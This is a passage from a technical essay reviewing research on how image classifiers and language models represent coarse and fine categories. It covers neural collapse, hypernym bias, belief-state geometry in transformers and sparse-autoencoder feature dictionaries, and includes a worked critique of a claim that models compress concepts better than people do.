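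Two theoretical results help explain the difference. Yang and colleagues proved that a simple network can keep subclasses apart even when they have the same label, but the subclasses in their model share no features. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) models subclasses that have both a shared feature and their own features. Training on coarse labels strengthens the network's response to the shared feature much faster than to the others, which it can hardly detect by the end. Birds share wings, beaks and feathers, so a network trained only on the label "bird" is closer to this second model.

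Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, found that networks can also lose fine distinctions they have already learned. They trained on the same 20 superclasses with supervised contrastive learning, which makes the outputs for images of the same superclass alike. A linear classifier's accuracy at naming the 100 original classes rose for about 200 passes through the data, reaching around 80% for some classes, and then fell to an average of 26%. Knowing the superclass and guessing among its five classes would give 20%, so little of the fine distinction was left. Adding a loss that matches altered copies of the same image raised the final average to 41%.

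The labels alone did not force this result. In a simplified linear model, Xue and colleagues proved that some solutions with the lowest possible loss still distinguish subclasses in new images, while the solution with the smallest weights does not. They conjecture that gradient descent tends towards such simple solutions. Architecture also matters, as Yang and colleagues found fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

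Many useful classifiers never reach full collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that collapse on the training images can fail to carry over to new ones. In *The Sign Code* (2026), networks trained for 80 passes on photographs of house numbers were right about 80% of the time, although most of these networks had more scatter within classes than between them.

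*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that learns to match pictures of organisms to their taxonomic names. After extensive training, the model's representations still varied within each species, in directions orthogonal to those that separate species. The paper attributes this partly to the names, which encode the taxonomic hierarchy and so keep the targets for different species from becoming equally far apart. A network can therefore represent two levels of abstraction at once, in different directions.

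### Coarse categories come first

In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) studied the order in which classifiers learn categories. They grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which belong to the WordNet hierarchy of word meanings, into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others. They also formed three random groups of the same sizes. This control is important because any coarse grouping is easier to get right by luck. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the real groups after 6 passes through the data, but needed 64 passes for the random ones.

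The likely reason is that classes in the same broad category share features, so the network has more examples to learn those features from. Malashin and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that early layers, which settle sooner, are enough for coarse categories, but later layers were better at distinguishing both coarse and fine categories. The other was that coarse categories depend less on fine visual detail, but they found no sign of this early in training.

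In the top layers, the correlation between class distances in the network and in WordNet rose quickly during the first five passes, peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined. Neural collapse would produce such a decline by making all the classes equally far apart. The most prominent level therefore depends on when training stops. Broad categories appear first, then the labelled classes arranged by similarity, and finally the labelled classes with their relationships gradually fading. Raising β in a bottleneck also introduces coarse distinctions before fine ones, but few people choose the stopping time with levels of abstraction in mind.

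### Human categories in language models

Language models learn to predict the next word rather than a category label. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for neural collapse, including that nearly identical inputs share a label and that training continues after errors reach zero. Ordinary text can't meet these conditions because the same words can continue in many ways, so finding a language model's categories requires a different method.

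In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic studies of human categories by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds, and include ratings of how typical each item is. Shani and colleagues took each model's embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) for every item and grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that looks for clusters that minimise the average squared distance between items and their cluster's centre.

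Agreement with the human categories is scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word the same embedding in every context, did about as well as many modern models.

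Broad human categories are thus fairly easy to recover from the statistics of text. But Shani and colleagues set the number of k-means clusters to match the number of human categories. Their scores therefore measure how well a model's embeddings match human categories at that level, but not whether a coarser or finer level would fit the embeddings better.

The models matched people less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured typicality in the models by the similarity between the embeddings of an item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. It was lower still in the layers that best matched the human categories. Some of the mismatch may come from using the name to represent the category, because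 the embedding of "bird" need not lie at the centre of the embeddings of individual birds.

Shani and colleagues also examined 57 copies of OLMo-7B saved during training. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and then improved slowly. The layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd. Like the image classifiers, the model acquired broad categories early. Without a similar measurement for finer categories, we can't tell whether the broad ones came first.

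### Whether models compress better than people

Shani and colleagues also concluded that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They scored each grouping C of the items X by

I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance from an item to its cluster's centre),

with β = 1 and lower scores counting as better. The first term is the entropy of the cluster label, and the second is the distortion, measured in the model's own embeddings. The clusters from k-means scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters they tried.

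The comparison strongly favours the models, because k-means minimises the same distortion that the score then measures. For a given number of clusters, no grouping can have less distortion than the best k-means solution. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the seal at 5:

| Grouping | Label entropy (bits) | Distortion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
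| Birds and mammals | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Best clusters from k-means | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The k-means clusters put the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal. This grouping and the human one both compress the animals to one bit. The human one scores worse only because it fits this model's distances less well, and those distances might reflect how much time each animal spends in water.

Distances from human judgements would probably give the same result, since k-means would still fit its clusters to those distances and people's categories would still differ from those clusters. The score also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every coordinate by ten multiplies the distortion by 100 and leaves the entropy unchanged, so β = 1 has no fixed meaning unless the embeddings have a common scale.

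A fairer test would score both groupings on something neither was fitted to, such as how well they predict the attributes people list for each item. Until someone does this, the experiment is evidence that human categories differ from the clusters in a model's embeddings, but not that people compress less efficiently.

### Distinctions that the next token does not require

Some experiments with language models avoid human categories altogether by generating text from a process whose ideal summary is known exactly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models, machines that move between hidden states at random and emit a token at each step. After reading some tokens, an ideal reader who knows how the machine works has a probability ηᵢ for each hidden state i. This list of probabilities is the belief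 state. After another token x, the new probability of state j is proportional to

Σ ηᵢ P(x, j | i), summed over i,

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j.

Different belief states can give the same forecast of the next token. One of the processes, also used by Still and colleagues, repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. After the first bit of a group, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But the first bit is needed to predict the third. A minimal sufficient statistic for the next token would therefore omit the first bit, while one for the whole future would keep it.

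Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on this process, using only next-token prediction. They fitted a linear formula that estimates the belief state from the network's internal activations. The process has 36 belief states, and the distances between them in the network closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95). The distances in the network matched those between the corresponding next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token alone.

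The complete belief state could be recovered only from the combined activations of all the layers, not from any single layer. The last layer needs only enough information to predict the next token, so it can drop the rest. Different parts of the same network may therefore be sufficient for different things.

Training favours information about the distant future because the network also has to predict later tokens. But a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could recompute this information when needed. A hand-built transformer predicts this process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the linear representations found in trained networks are an experimental finding, not a logical necessity. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which carry a summary forward from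 one token to the next, also represent belief states linearly.

These experiments also help distinguish the predictive criterion from the redundancy criterion. In the process with the random bits, a reader who knows where the groups begin is in one of five belief states. These are the causal states, and they are an exact natural latent between the infinite past and the infinite future because later tokens also reveal which one the process was in. The other 31 belief states belong to a reader who is still unsure where the groups begin. Later tokens can reveal where the groups began, but not how unsure the reader was, so the redundancy criterion would drop these distinctions, even though the network represented them.

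The contrast is sharper for another process, Mess3. Any sequence of its tokens can follow any other, so the text so far and its continuation have no common part, and the exact redundancy criterion keeps nothing. Yet the network's last layer reproduced the belief states in detail, including their fractal arrangement. The predictive criterion implies this result, which is unsurprising in a network trained to predict.

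Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, and the language models had not been trained on such processes. For each combination of process and language model, a linear formula recovered the belief states from the best layer with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

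These figures are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because the formulas also did surprisingly well on sequences without the longer-range structure. A better test is whether the activations predict the belief state more accurately than the true next-token probabilities do. They did in two of the four families of processes, and the results were mixed in a third. The test can't be used for the fourth, Mess3, because its next-token probabilities determine the belief state.

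Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state in the activations with a different one, and the models' predictions shifted to match the new one. They note that it is unresolved whether the information beyond the next token affects later predictions.

Networks can also give up some accuracy for a simpler representation. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the outputs of five small processes into single tokens. Tracking every combination of the processes' hidden states takes 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. When the processes were independent, tracking them separately lost nothing, and the trained network used about 10 dimensions. When the processes depended on one another, networks still began with the separate representation, which predicts less well, and added dimensions later.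 This resembles an information bottleneck that starts with a low β, although complexity is measured in dimensions instead of bits. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this line of work to text generated by interacting agents.

None of this determines whether a model of ordinary language would favour "bird" or "robin". Almost any detail of a text might matter later, so a summary sufficient to predict all later text would keep both categories. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that the full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer has. Real models must therefore compress it, and it is still unknown which distinctions they drop.

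### Dictionaries of features

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find the concepts in a language model without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to one recognisable property of the text, such as a mention of birds. They choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature like birds into narrower ones, such as robins and crows.

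Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found evidence that the features are not the model's true units. If they were, a large enough dictionary would list them all and further growth would not change them. By combining features from autoencoders of different sizes, they showed that smaller dictionaries lack information that larger ones contain. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they are not basic units. They suggest looking for such units in another way or choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

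The preference for few active features can also distort the hierarchy. Suppose a model represents most birds by a direction b and robins by b + r. A dictionary containing b and r describes a robin with two active features. A dictionary containing b and b + r describes every bird just as well but needs only one active feature for a robin. If a tenth of the birds are robins, the average number of active features per bird falls from 1.1 to 1. But the feature that appears to mean "bird" is now inactive for robins. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it can make a model seem to lack a general concept that its hidden states contain.

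Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka dictionaries, are designed to prevent this. The first part of the dictionary, perhaps 1,000 features, has to reconstruct the hidden states by itself, and so do progressively larger parts. If the first part has no room for a robin feature, its bird feature has to be active for robins too. Like a condensation, a nested dictionary keeps several levels, but the user still chooses the size of each part.

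Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that some features have several hidden meanings and some duplicate others. The features therefore depend partly on the autoencoder, so a feature for robins in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model itself represents robins as a single category.

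### Whether different networks agree

If natural abstractions exist, networks with different architectures should agree on them. The accuracies that Malashin and colleagues report for ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18 roughly indicate the level of abstraction at which networks agree. If one network classifies a fraction a of the images correctly and another a fraction b, then both are correct, and therefore agree, on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the images.

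| Task | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-18 accuracy | Minimum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original classes | 79% | 69.8% | 48.8% |
| Three random groups | 87.6% | 83% | 70.6% |
| Artefacts, animals and others | 97.7% | 96.3% | 94.0% |

The networks must agree on almost all images at the coarse level, and the random groups show that having only three possible answers doesn't fully explain this. When a network predicts the wrong class, that class is usually in the same broad category as the right one. But both networks were trained on the same labels, so their agreement is weaker evidence for natural abstractions than agreement between networks trained without such labels would be.

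The results of Shani and colleagues point the same way. All the language models they tested matched broad human categories better than chance, but most matched people's typicality ratings only weakly. These results compare models with people, though, and two models could differ from human ratings in the same way.

A direct test of natural latents would measure both the mediation error and the redundancy error of a concept inside a network, such as "bird" over two patches of a photograph. None of the experiments on merged labels, belief states or feature dictionaries measured both errors. The belief-state experiments come closest, because an exact belief state mediates between the past and the future, but they did not measure how well the future alone determines the belief state.
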